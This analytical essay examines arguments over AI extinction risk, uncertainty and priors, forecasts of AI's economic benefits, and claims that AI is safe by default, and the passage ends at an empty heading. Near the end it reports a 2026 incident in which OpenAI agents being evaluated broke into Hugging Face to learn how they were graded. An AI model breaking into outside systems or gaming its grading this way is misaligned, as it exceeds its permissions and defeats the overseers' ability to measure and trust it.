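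Both of these borrowed figures are weaker than they look. A population that gradually evolved into its successor was not killed by it. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten also disputes the general idea that greater intelligence makes it easy for one species to destroy another. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they couldn't get rid of the mice around them. Humans are the main example of such dominance, and one example isn't enough to establish a trend.

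A hundred inventions without an extinction is too short a record to show that the extinction rate per invention is about 0%. If each invention had carried a 1% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all hundred would have been 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a clean record would be no surprise. At 3% each, the chance would have been about 5%. The record therefore counts against rates much above 3% but can't distinguish 1% from zero. We're all confident that the plough carried far less than a 1% chance of extinction because we know how ploughs work, not because of this record. There is also a selection effect, since nobody would be left to record an invention that killed everyone, and so survivors will always count zero extinctions, even if the risk was high.

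*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a blunter version of the base-rate argument. It argues that because humans have never gone extinct, estimates of the threat from technology should start from zero. The post concedes that the past is only a limited guide, but no evidence can raise an estimate that literally starts from zero. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the new evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Presumably the post means that estimates should start very low and rise only with evidence. That is more reasonable, but somebody then has to decide how low to start, because the absence of past extinctions doesn't determine the number.

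Alexander's second reconstruction relies on the number of possible futures. If there are a hundred and everyone dies in only one, the chance of that is 1%. He makes the same argument about the starship. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion, buy uranium or settle on Venus, or they might have died long ago. With enough such possibilities, the chance that they kill everyone falls to 1%, and listing more could bring it below 0.5%. This works only if every possibility listed is equally likely, and there is no reason to think so.

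Cowen's remark that all specific scenarios are unlikely has a related problem, because an outcome can be much more likely than any one of the scenarios it covers. Any particular bridge hand of 13 cards has a chance of about one in 635 billion, yet about 30% of hands contain no ace, because so many different hands lack one. "AI causes human extinction" also covers many particular futures, which differ in the year, the kind of system and the way people die. Cowen may be right that each of them is very unlikely, but it doesn't follow that extinction is very unlikely.

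In the third reconstruction, anyone who can't prove that a risk exists has to treat it as zero. Alexander compares this to the start of the COVID pandemic, when doctors found no studies of whether the virus passed between people and announced that there was no evidence it did. By his account, they treated this as a reason not to bother with quarantine. But they also had no evidence that it *couldn't* pass between people. Alexander accepts that missing evidence sometimes justifies a low estimate. If there's no evidence that a drug cures cancer, it probably doesn't, because most things don't cure cancer. But that estimate depends on a good base rate, so the third reconstruction doesn't help someone who lacks one.

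### Replies from Cowen and Mowshowitz

Cowen answered in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023) that Alexander's post was "a gross misrepresentation". He complained that Alexander had ignored Knightian uncertainty, the argument about China, and his point that AI progress was happening anyway. He added that people can't do more to make AI safe until they have seen more of that progress.

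Some of this is fair, since Cowen never wrote that everything would be fine, and Alexander's summary leaves out most of his reasons for going ahead. But the arguments about China and inevitability are about whether anyone can stop AI, and AI could be dangerous even if no one can. Alexander replied with a comparison to climate change, summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI 6 Agents of Change* (2023). If American security officials cared more about beating China than about the climate, and China wouldn't stop burning coal, that would be a serious obstacle to reducing warming. But it wouldn't make warming harmless or be a good reason to give up on reducing it.

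Knightian uncertainty is more relevant to the size of the risk, but it doesn't support Cowen's claim that AI catastrophe is "pretty unlikely". If catastrophe is uncertain in Knight's sense, Cowen can only say that he doesn't know how likely it is.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, had already answered Cowen at length. He agrees with Cowen about almost every earlier technology and about the AI systems of the time. They disagree mainly about whether disaster or success requires more things to go a particular way. Cowen sees the case for extinction as a long chain of speculative steps, while Mowshowitz thinks it takes very few. In his account, people build systems that are faster and more intelligent than themselves and that anyone can copy, somebody gives those systems ambitious goals, and the more capable party ends up in control. He thinks most of the details could be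 wrong without changing the result, whereas a good outcome requires specific things to go right. As for the plane, he answers that if everyone will have to board one eventually, he would work on airline safety first.

Mowshowitz's view is a theory about what happens when something more capable than people starts to pursue goals. It may be wrong, and it would do badly if we asked whether anyone has checked it, but it doesn't rest on ignorance alone. He also offers an argument that does. He suggests that if we were truly agnostic, we should expect a bad future, because most possible arrangements of matter contain nothing that humans value. This is no better than the list of a hundred futures, because nobody picks the future at random from the possible arrangements of matter. Developers try to make systems that people want, and the two sides disagree about whether they succeed.

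In April 2023 Cowen made a different and better challenge in Marginal Revolution. He asked whether anyone had published a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk from artificial general intelligence was fairly high. He had asked GPT-4 and several people who ought to know, and none of them could name one. He argued that if the chance is really 30% or more, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanism. He asked readers what they would infer about any other field with such a gap, but added that the gap didn't make the claims wrong.

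Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that people in the field hadn't tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers, but he doubted that a formal model would help much. He meant his own paper to establish the danger as a credible scientific hypothesis, and he thought that most people who found it credible would want it investigated whether they put its probability at 10% or 90%. As with the tournament's estimates, people can decide to fund research despite a range that wide, but they would need a narrower one to decide to halt development.

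Cowen hasn't become more worried since. Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him telling the magazine The Point that he has "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world. An agnostic can say that too, as long as he doesn't then treat the risk as small.

### Whether total uncertainty means 50%

Alexander ends his Astral Codex Ten post by proposing that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as the claim that "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. He adds that anyone who prefers another number must have a reason beyond uncertainty and should say what it is.

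With bloxors this is quite persuasive. Both words are meaningless, so there is no reason to favour the statement over its denial. The trouble starts when there is more than one way to divide up the possibilities, because an equal share then depends on the division:

| Division of the possible outcomes | Equal share for extinction |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or no extinction | 50% |
| Extinction, survival under the control of AI, survival with great benefits, or survival with little change | 25% |
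| Extinction, or one of 99 different ways of surviving | 1% |
| One of 99 different ways of going extinct, or survival | 99% |

The facts about AI are the same in every row. A person who really knew nothing would have no reason to prefer one division over another, so they couldn't choose a percentage based on ignorance alone.

Alexander's rule also leads to contradictions when applied to several statements at once. Someone totally uncertain about both "AI will kill everyone by 2050" and "AI will kill everyone by 2100" would give each 50%. But the second statement is true whenever the first is, so the two can be equally likely only if there is no chance that AI will kill everyone between 2050 and 2100. That is a very confident forecast for someone who started with no information.

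Replacing the lists with an even spread of belief over a scale doesn't help, because the answer depends on which scale is used. Suppose someone knows only that the yearly chance of catastrophe is between one in 10,000 and one in 100. If they treat every yearly chance in that range as equally likely, the average is about 0.5%. But those yearly chances correspond to average waits of 10,000 years and 100 years. If they instead treat every average wait in that range as equally likely, the average yearly chance is ln(100)/9,900, or about 0.05%, which is a tenth of the first answer even though they know nothing more.

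Alexander's objection to the list of a hundred alien futures therefore applies to his own rule. "We die" and "we don't die" make a list of two, and there is no more reason to think those two equally likely than to think the hundred are. He didn't use the rule to estimate the risk from AI, though. He says his 33% came from a lot of thought, and he offers the 50% mainly to challenge Cowen, who had called the risk "distant" without giving reasons. Cowen should give reasons for calling it that, as should anyone who puts the risk at 50%.

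### Where doubt does move a low estimate

There is one situation where doubt legitimately raises an estimate. Suppose someone has an argument that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million. The argument might contain a mistake, and if it does, the person needs some other estimate to fall back on. The overall chance is then

(1 − q) × a + q × b,

where a is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, q is the chance that the argument is wrong, and b is the chance of catastrophe if it is wrong.

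If a is one in a million, q is 1% and b is 5%, the first part is about 0.0001% and the second is 0.05%. The total is about 0.05%, roughly 500 times the original figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so improving the argument until a is one in a billion would barely change the total. To get a much lower total, the person would have to become surer that the argument is sound, for example by having others check it or by finding a second argument that doesn't share its assumptions.

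This check is useful for very low estimates. Yann LeCun's p(doom) is below 0.01%. If his fallback estimate, the one he would give if his reasons were wrong, were 5%, he would have to be at least 99.8% sure of those reasons to justify a p(doom) that low. That is a lot of confidence in any argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet. LeCun could reply that 5% is far too high a fallback, and the calculation isn't much help in deciding whether he is right.

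The result depends heavily on q and b, as the following table shows for the same one-in-a-million argument.

| Chance the argument is wrong (q) | If b is 0.1% | If b is 5% | If b is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0002% | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% |

The lowest and highest totals differ by a factor of about 10,000. One might get a rough value of q from how often similar arguments have turned out to contain serious mistakes, although it's hard to say which arguments are similar. The fallback estimate, b, is harder to determine. It is the estimate the person would have made without the argument, and the tournament's forecasters couldn't agree on that number. It is not the risk if the *conclusion* is false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

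The same formula lowers high estimates. Suppose someone has an argument that catastrophe is 99% likely, with a 20% chance that the argument is wrong and a fallback estimate of 5%. The total is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 80%. With that fallback, Roman Yampolskiy would have to be about 99% sure of his reasons to justify a p(doom) above 99%. Doubt about an argument moves a person's estimate towards whatever they would have believed without it, which could be high or low.

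### Thorstad and Chappell

The philosophers David Thorstad and Richard Yetter Chappell disagree about what people should believe before they hear a good argument. Their dispute is partly about longtermism, the view that we should give very great weight to how our actions affect the far future. Many longtermists rely on the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall very low if humanity gets through the next few centuries.

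The hypothesis matters because it affects how long humanity can expect to last. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20% per century, humanity could expect about five more centuries, so avoiding extinction in this one would gain comparatively little. If the risk soon fell by a factor of 10,000, to 0.002% per century, the expected future would be about 50,000 centuries, or five million years.

Thorstad says in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) that this hypothesis is implausible at the outset and that nobody has provided enough evidence for it. He says the same of the claim that AI poses a significant near-term existential risk that people can do something about. He complains that longtermists, instead of providing evidence, often assign the hypothesis a "nontrivial" probability, such as 1%, and argue that this is enough with so much at stake. For example, a policy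 with a 1% chance of doing 100,000 units of good and a 99% chance of doing one unit has an expected value of about 1,000 units.

Thorstad's first objection is that the same reasoning could be used for any claim. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to endless Christmas carols. That would be very bad, but nobody should give it a probability of 1%, and he would happily go below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. His second objection is that competing claims about the future can't be true together, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, and at most a hundred of them can have a probability of 1%. There are countless such claims, so nearly all of them must have tiny probabilities. The strong versions of the time of perils hypothesis also combine several claims: that the risk is now perhaps 10–20% per century, that it will drop within a few centuries, that it will drop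 by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will then stay low for a million years or longer. If each had a 10% chance given the ones before it, all four together would have a chance of one in 10,000.

His third objection is that each further use of the move reduces the expected value again. Longtermists may need it once for the time of perils, again for the size of the future population and again for their moral theory. Giving one claim a probability of 1% divides the expected value by a hundred, and doing this for a dozen claims divides it by 10²⁴ if the claims are independent.

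Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used the 1% figure to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade anyone who thinks the true figure is negligible. He argued that Thorstad had only called the case for the time of perils "inconclusive" in his earlier paper, which isn't enough to rule out high stakes. He also finds the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils. Chappell seems right about the logic. The case for a hypothesis can be inconclusive even when the hypothesis is 40% likely, so someone who wants to set it aside has to argue that it is extremely unlikely, as Thorstad now does.

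Elsewhere Chappell defends a nontrivial estimate of existential risk. He leans towards about 1% this century from all causes and regards anything from 0.1% to 5% as reasonable, though he admits that he couldn't defend these numbers firmly. He argues that we can estimate the risk by looking at humanity's record of survival, asking experts, or judging the arguments about each danger directly. Some of these approaches give alarming estimates, and anyone who ends up near zero has to be almost certain that all of the alarming ones are mistaken. Chappell considers that near-certainty the extreme position. His argument has the same form as the calculation about mistaken arguments, and it also depends on how much weight the alarming approaches deserve.

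Both philosophers accept that extreme claims need strong support, but they disagree about which claims are extreme. Thorstad thinks detailed stories about a dangerous present and a safe future cover only a few unlikely possibilities among countless others. Chappell thinks people who claim that nothing of the kind will happen are unjustifiably confident about centuries of unknown technology. Cowen and Mowshowitz disagree about AI in much the same way. Each side treats the outcome it doubts as the narrow one, but, as with the bloxors, one can make almost any outcome look narrow by describing it in more detail, or broad by describing it in less.

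Thorstad and Chappell disagree partly because they are assessing different claims. Thorstad can be right that the full time of perils story deserves a very low probability, since several things must all come true for it to hold. Chappell can also be right that "AI causes an existential catastrophe this century" doesn't deserve one, since that claim covers every way a catastrophe could happen and doesn't depend on what happens over the next million years. Someone deciding whether to restrict AI doesn't need to accept the full story, because a catastrophe that killed everyone alive today would be bad enough on its own.

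Thorstad and Chappell would still disagree about the second claim. "The risk is 15%" and "the risk is below one in a million" are both strong statements, and someone who knew nothing would have no grounds for either. Thorstad says the only way forward is to argue about how plausible the competing claims are. Chappell agrees that settling that disagreement would matter, but he doesn't accept that the burden of proof is all on his side.

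## Put forecasts of AI's benefits to the same tests

Some people who call forecasts of extinction unscientific also make sweeping forecasts of AI's benefits. The clearest case is Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay the firm published in June 2023, he calls the position of people who fear extinction "non-scientific" and asks them, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asks how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. Later he writes that AI, if allowed to spread, "may cause the most dramatic and sustained economic boom of all time".

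By October, Andreessen (2023) sounded more certain. He wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he called the deaths that the missing AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

This fits the definition of a selective appeal fairly well. Testing the claim about lives would require comparing deaths in a world that slowed AI down with deaths in the same world without the slowdown, and nobody can observe both. Andreessen doesn't name a result that would prove him wrong. He also tells readers to be suspicious of people who are paid to warn about AI, but his firm makes money when AI companies grow.

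He could reply that new technology has a long record of helping people, whereas extinction has no record. He mentions vaccines and the Green Revolution, and says that every major technology has led to more jobs at higher wages. That would be a reason to treat the two forecasts differently, and the record gives some support to a modest forecast of AI's benefits. But it can't do much to support his forecast of what would happen if AI replaced all human labour, because he says productivity growth would then be "absolutely stratospheric, far beyond any historical precedent".

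Besides appealing to uncertainty, Andreessen argues that AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. If that were right, he wouldn't need to complain about untestable hypotheses, but it is a claim about safety that needs its own support. The toaster comparison is also hard to reconcile with the boom he forecasts, in which a machine can do every human job.

Some officials have since argued in a similar way. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, a February 2026 speech in New Delhi, Kratsios (2026), the director of the White House science office, complained about policy that focuses on "safety and speculative risks". He also said that AI would "drive unprecedented prosperity" if people embrace it and exercise its power well. That condition matters because people who exercised AI's power well would presumably avoid catastrophe too. Even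 with that condition, his forecast of unprecedented prosperity is about as speculative as the risks he dismisses.

US Vice President JD Vance is a weaker example. In *Remarks*, given at a summit in Paris, Vance (2025) said that such gatherings were often "too risk averse", that restricting AI would paralyse a very promising technology, and that AI would make people more prosperous. He may be too optimistic, but he didn't argue that nobody can estimate the risks, so he wasn't holding others to a standard that his own forecast would fail.

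### Past technologies as a guide

Judging every forecast of AI's benefits by Andreessen's would be unfair. An economist who expects AI to add half a percentage point to annual growth is claiming much less than someone who expects it to cure most diseases, and has much better precedents for that claim.

Economists usually compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), lists three features of such a technology: it spreads widely, it leads to many related inventions, and the core technology keeps improving. The paper cites earlier work that found AI appears to have all three.

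Past cases give a rough idea of how large AI's economic benefits could be. The usual measure is total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, growth in this measure rose by 0.6 percentage points during the computing boom of the late 1990s. In the decades after the Second World War, productivity by this measure grew by about 2% a year from all causes. AI's benefits may also be delayed, since electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity only decades after they came into wide use.

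If a forecaster switches the reference class for AI from computers to electricity, the size and date of the expected benefit will change, but the forecaster will probably still expect one. The reference classes for extinction are much less helpful because they produce estimates from about 0% to about 100%.

This reference class has a selection problem. People tend to call something a general-purpose technology only after it has transformed the economy, so the class leaves out technologies that once looked just as promising and did less. Nuclear power is an obvious candidate. Andreessen and Kratsios both cite it as a lost source of abundance, and Andreessen blames excessive caution. Even if he is right about the cause, a forecaster has to allow for the chance that something similar happens to AI. A forecast based only on the successful cases will overestimate the expected benefit.

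### How economists build a growth estimate

There is also a theory behind the modest forecasts. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting. It holds that a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the size of the improvement times that part's share of the economy. For AI, this means multiplying four numbers:

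share of tasks AI could affect × share of those worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour's share of all costs.

MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives the first three inputs. About 20% of US job tasks are exposed to AI, it will be profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, and AI saves about 27% of the cost where people use it. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which uses the same method, puts labour's share at 57%. The calculation then goes as follows:

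- 20% × 23% = 4.6% of tasks affected within ten years.
- 4.6% × 27% = about 1.2% of labour costs saved.
- 1.2% × 57% = about 0.7% of all costs saved.

So productivity would be about 0.7% higher after ten years, which is 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowers this to roughly 0.5% because he expects AI to help less with harder tasks. He expects GDP to rise more, by about 1%, because firms would also invest more. He told MIT that people shouldn't belittle 0.5%, but that it was "disappointing relative to the promises" from the industry.

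The formula is standard, but its inputs are less certain. The 27% comes from experiments. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which may be a poor guide to language models. The 20% is largely a judgement about which tasks AI could help with.

Different inputs give a much larger answer. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* assumes that all the exposed tasks will be worth automating, since running AI is cheap compared with professional wages. It also replaces the 27% with a projected productivity gain of 175.1%. Multiplying 19.9%, 175.1% and 57% gives about 20% over ten years, 28 times the figure in the worked example.

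Part of that jump comes from treating a productivity gain as a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. If workers get 175.1% more done in an hour, each task takes about 64% less time, and using 64% as the saving gives about 7%, not 20%. Someone could reasonably defend either 0.7% or 7%, so the theory is more useful for explaining where a benefit would come from than for estimating its size.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a different criticism, that Acemoglu leaves out the most important source of growth, AI speeding up research. It argues that even a fairly mild change, such as more fields using large amounts of computing power to make discoveries, could double the rate of productivity growth. This is a fair objection to treating Acemoglu's number as an upper limit, but the omission alone doesn't show that the benefit is large.

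### Explosive growth and cures for most diseases

Models of explosive growth start from the source that Acemoglu leaves out. If AI can do research as well as ordinary work, a richer economy can build more computers, which do more research, which makes the economy richer still. In a stripped-down version, output Y changes over time according to

dY/dt = aY^(1+b).

If b is zero, output grows by the same percentage every year. If b is positive, the percentage keeps rising, and the equation gives infinite output at a finite date. Energy and materials would run short before that happened, but growth could become extremely fast first. If b is negative, growth slows.

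The sign of b depends largely on whether AI adds to research faster than new ideas become harder to find. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) accounts for ideas becoming harder to find by making AI's contribution to productivity growth shrink as productivity rises. There has never been an economy where AI does most of the research, so nobody has measured b under those conditions.

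Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Their forecast is a personal judgement about an unprecedented event several decades away, with the same weaknesses as a p(doom). They also list alignment problems among the things that could prevent explosive growth.

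Forecasts of explosive growth and forecasts of extinction usually both assume that somebody will build AI that can do nearly everything people can. Anyone who relies on the growth forecasts therefore can't consistently call that assumption too speculative when dismissing extinction as science fiction. Some people accept the assumption in both cases, such as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has predicted very rapid medical progress and also warned about catastrophe.

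Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, discuss the claim that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. This claim goes beyond precedent, because researchers have learned to cure or prevent many individual diseases but have never done so for most diseases within a few years. A common objection is that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks.

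Suppose finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. Even if AI found the drug in a day, testing would still take eight years. AI could also help by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail or by finding many at once, but someone would have to show how much difference this would make. Kapoor and colleagues accept that trials are a bottleneck and think the useful question is how to speed them up, perhaps by doing more of the testing on computers. So it is reasonable to expect AI to help produce some new treatments, but curing nearly everything would require changes well beyond AI.

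### How far the estimates disagree

Economists made the growth estimates below between 2023 and 2025. AI has improved a great deal since, so the estimates are now mostly of historical interest. They come from Acemoglu, the Wharton Budget Model, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and the economist Anton Korinek, who modelled an economy where AI can do most people's jobs. Karger and colleagues give most of the figures. The Goldman Sachs figures come from MIT Sloan and *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*. Where a source gives only a total, the table spreads it over ten years.

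| Estimate | What would grow | Percentage points a year from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Total factor productivity | 0.07 |
| Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | GDP and productivity | 0.15 |
| OECD, 2025 | Output per worker, in countries highly exposed to AI | 0.4–1.3 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Total factor productivity | 0.5–1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | World GDP | 0.7 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Output per worker | 1.5 |
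| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | Productivity | 1.8 |
| Korinek, 2024 | Productivity, if AI can do most jobs | Over 18 in total |

The measures differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. But Goldman Sachs's higher figure is about 20 times Acemoglu's, and Korinek's is more than 250 times Acemoglu's. After ten years, Acemoglu's rate would make an economy 0.7% more productive than otherwise, Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points would add about 16%, and growth of 18% a year would multiply output per worker by five. According to MIT Sloan, the consultancy McKinsey estimates $17.1–25.6 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of the world economy, but that figure can't be put on the same scale as the others because it has no date.

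So the full set of benefit estimates spreads about as widely as the tournament's extinction estimates but, unlike those, every estimate in the table is above zero. Economists largely agree that AI will add something to growth, though they disagree about how much.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the spread in forecasts mainly to AI researchers expecting artificial general intelligence when most economists don't. That explains much of the difference between published models. But when Karger and colleagues asked people to assume particular levels of AI progress, most of the disagreement remained. Experts who imagined the same highly capable systems still disagreed about their economic effects. This is better evidence on what divides forecasters, because everyone was answering the same question.

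Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The increase is fairly modest, and the groups agree well enough for ordinary economic planning.

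The agreement disappears for very capable AI. Economists gave a 14% chance that by 2030 AI would outperform people at most mental and physical tasks. In that case, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%, with an 80% range of 1.0% to 7.0%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Over 25 years, an economy growing by 7% a year becomes more than five times as large, while one growing by 1% becomes about 1.3 times as large. AI experts' median forecast was higher but still far from explosive growth, at 5.3% according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

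Some of the economists mentioned existential risk when they explained their forecasts. They were right to, because a forecast of average growth over several decades has to allow for the possibility of disaster. If p is the chance of catastrophe, G the benefit without one and L the loss with one, the expected result is

(1 − p)G − pL.

Someone who thinks nobody can estimate p can still forecast G, the benefit if all goes well. But they can't know that AI's benefits will outweigh its harms, because that depends on p.

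Later surveys are less precise. In October 2026, the Financial Times asked 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe about AI. 冷眸's *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (2026) reports that 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly from AI over the next ten years. This figure doesn't measure how large the gains will be. NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026), which covered 151 American business economists in September, describes them as optimistic about AI and productivity but increasingly concerned about how companies are financing AI.

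### Predictions and measured results

Growth forecasts are easier to check than extinction forecasts because governments publish GDP and productivity figures several times a year. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare its respondents' forecasts with what happens, and by the early 2030s it should have some idea whether economists or AI experts did better.

Measuring how much of any growth AI caused is harder. American productivity growth has picked up recently, but Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, think the causes probably predate generative AI. They find that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far. This doesn't refute Goldman Sachs's forecast, which covers the ten years after businesses widely adopt AI. But a forecast without a fixed starting date is hard to refute, and Andreessen makes a similar complaint about warnings of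 extinction.

The evidence about individual tasks is much better. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave an AI coding assistant to randomly selected developers. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed about 26% more tasks. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, but random selection makes it likely that the assistant caused the difference.

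The next step is to find out how much of such a gain reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They compared how the two groups' work changed at each stage of making software.

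Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding AI agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and released software only 30% more often.

The 180% and the 30% are not quite comparable. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* explains that the researchers didn't estimate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software. Without them, the comparison is between 140% more commits and 30% more releases, which is still a very large gap.

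Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. A value this low means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. The following example is not theirs, but it uses their value. Suppose code (C) and human review (R) both start at 1 and matter equally. Output is then

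(½C⁻³ + ½R⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26% unless people also do more reviewing.

The growth formula, which multiplies a gain by its share of the economy, works well for small improvements. But in this example it would predict that twice as much code raises output by 50%, more than double the correct figure. The formula is therefore more reliable for a 27% saving than for a 175% gain. If AI learns to do the reviewing too, reviewing will limit output less.

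Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the extra software. Of four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose in three and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also couldn't see most software that companies make for their own use. They warn that results from software may not apply to other industries, which have used AI less.

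### Which benefits an opponent of restriction can rely on

Benefits that have already been measured are not forecasts. Someone who opposes a ban on today's coding assistants can cite the results of Cui's trials with developers, and doubt about the future doesn't weaken those results. The same is true of harms that AI has already caused.

Modest forecasts for the next decade are less secure, but they do much better on the four tests than extinction estimates. They have reasonable precedents and a theory with some measured parts, most forecasters agree on the direction, and results will arrive soon enough to score the forecasters. An opponent of restriction can cite them without being selective about uncertainty. Forecasts of explosive growth and of cures for most diseases fail most of the tests, for much the same reasons extinction estimates do.

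Restrictions would often leave the best-supported benefits in place. If training of more powerful systems halted, existing tools would remain, and businesses could spend years learning to use them better. The modest forecasts include some gains from more powerful systems, but the claim that a halt would deprive humanity of an age of abundance relies on the transformative forecasts. A wider range of possible benefits also means a wider range of catastrophe probabilities at which a halt would be worth the benefits lost.

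None of this much weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because they don't promise an age of abundance. With Bommasani, they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they doubt predictions that it will compress a century of progress into a few years, because people and organisations change slowly. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to forecasts of rapid job losses. Companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new ability affects the economy. The delays with electricity and computers support this, as does the gap between code and releases.

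They do say that restrictions can cut the public off from useful tools, but that claim doesn't require a grand forecast when the tools are already in use. They also recognise that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for a company to reorganise. They rely instead on society's ability to defend itself, and whether ordinary defences will be enough is a separate forecast.

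## Put claims that AI is safe by default to the same tests

Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case that ordinary defences will be enough in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay is called "AI as Normal Technology", like the blog that carried their 2024 essay. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but did so gradually, and they argue that people can stay in control of AI without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". They don't use the phrase "safety by default", and they want regulation to fill the gaps that markets leave. But their case against restriction relies on something close to it. They give three grounds, and AI companies have offered evidence for a fourth:

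- Companies make more money from products they can control, so they will build controllable AI.
- People adopt AI slowly where errors are costly, which leaves time to find and fix its faults.
- Ordinary controls such as audits and fail-safes can contain AI even if nobody solves alignment.
- Current training methods already produce well-behaved models.

### Whether safety pays

Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. They credit Waymo with a strong safety culture and the best safety results. Cruise put its cars on the road more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla was also aggressive, and Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't yet tell how much that would hurt the company.

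Four companies are a small sample. The example also shows less about markets than it seems to, because Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind, and a licence that a regulator can take away is a restriction. In their older examples of garment making, meatpacking, mining and the steamboat trade, competing companies neglected safety until regulators made them bear the cost. Social media companies still underinvest in safety, arguably because it is very hard to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm.

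So there is a good reference class here, and a well-tested economic theory that companies take care when they will pay for the harm they do. But this theory predicts too little care against a catastrophe, since a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected cost is $1 trillion to the world but only $10 billion to the company, so the company has little commercial reason to spend more than $10 billion on prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem. They write that a big enough company might destroy civilisation along with itself, and they treat this as a reason to prevent such concentrations of power.

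In 2026 the incentive failed in a more ordinary way. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got access to the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that known methods would have prevented this, and admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. OpenAI had plenty of money and expertise, and a reputation to lose, so their prediction should have held best for a company like it.

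### Whether slow adoption leaves enough time

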